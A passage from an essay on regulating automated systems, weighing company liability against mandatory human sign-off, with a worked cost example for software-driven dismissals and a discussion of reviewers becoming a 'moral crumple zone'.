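Those who favour liability alone can point to the oversized order. The warehouse pays for its own mistake, so it has good reason to check orders when checking is worth the cost. It also knows its error rate and its planners' wages better than a lawmaker does. A law requiring sign-off for every stock movement would cost many companies more than the mistakes it prevented.

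This argument depends on the company bearing the loss. Suppose software gets 2% of dismissals wrong, each wrongful dismissal costs the worker $20,000, and a reviewer who catches 60% of them costs $60 per case:

average harm prevented by a review = 2% × 60% × $20,000 = $240

The review is clearly worthwhile for society. But if only one wronged worker in ten is compensated, the review costs the company $60 and saves it an average of $24 in damages, so a company that considered only its own costs would skip it.

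Making liability claims easier to win, as the EU has done for defective products, would help. But a worker may not know that software made the decision, and UNCITRAL acknowledges that AI's actions can be hard to explain or trace. Money is also a poor remedy for a serious injury, and a small company may be unable to pay enough. These are good reasons to require action before harm occurs, though not always sign-off. An independent test of a robot's brake protects people far better than having a person approve its movements.

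Sign-off makes most sense for dismissals, which are infrequent and have serious consequences for someone other than the company. The reviewer needs enough time and information to disagree, and the authority to stop the dismissal. Otherwise the requirement may protect the company more than the worker. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people with little control over an automated system can be blamed for its failures. A planner who has to approve 200 orders a day would be in a similar position after missing the one for 2,400 cartons, even though the company chose both the agent and the workload.
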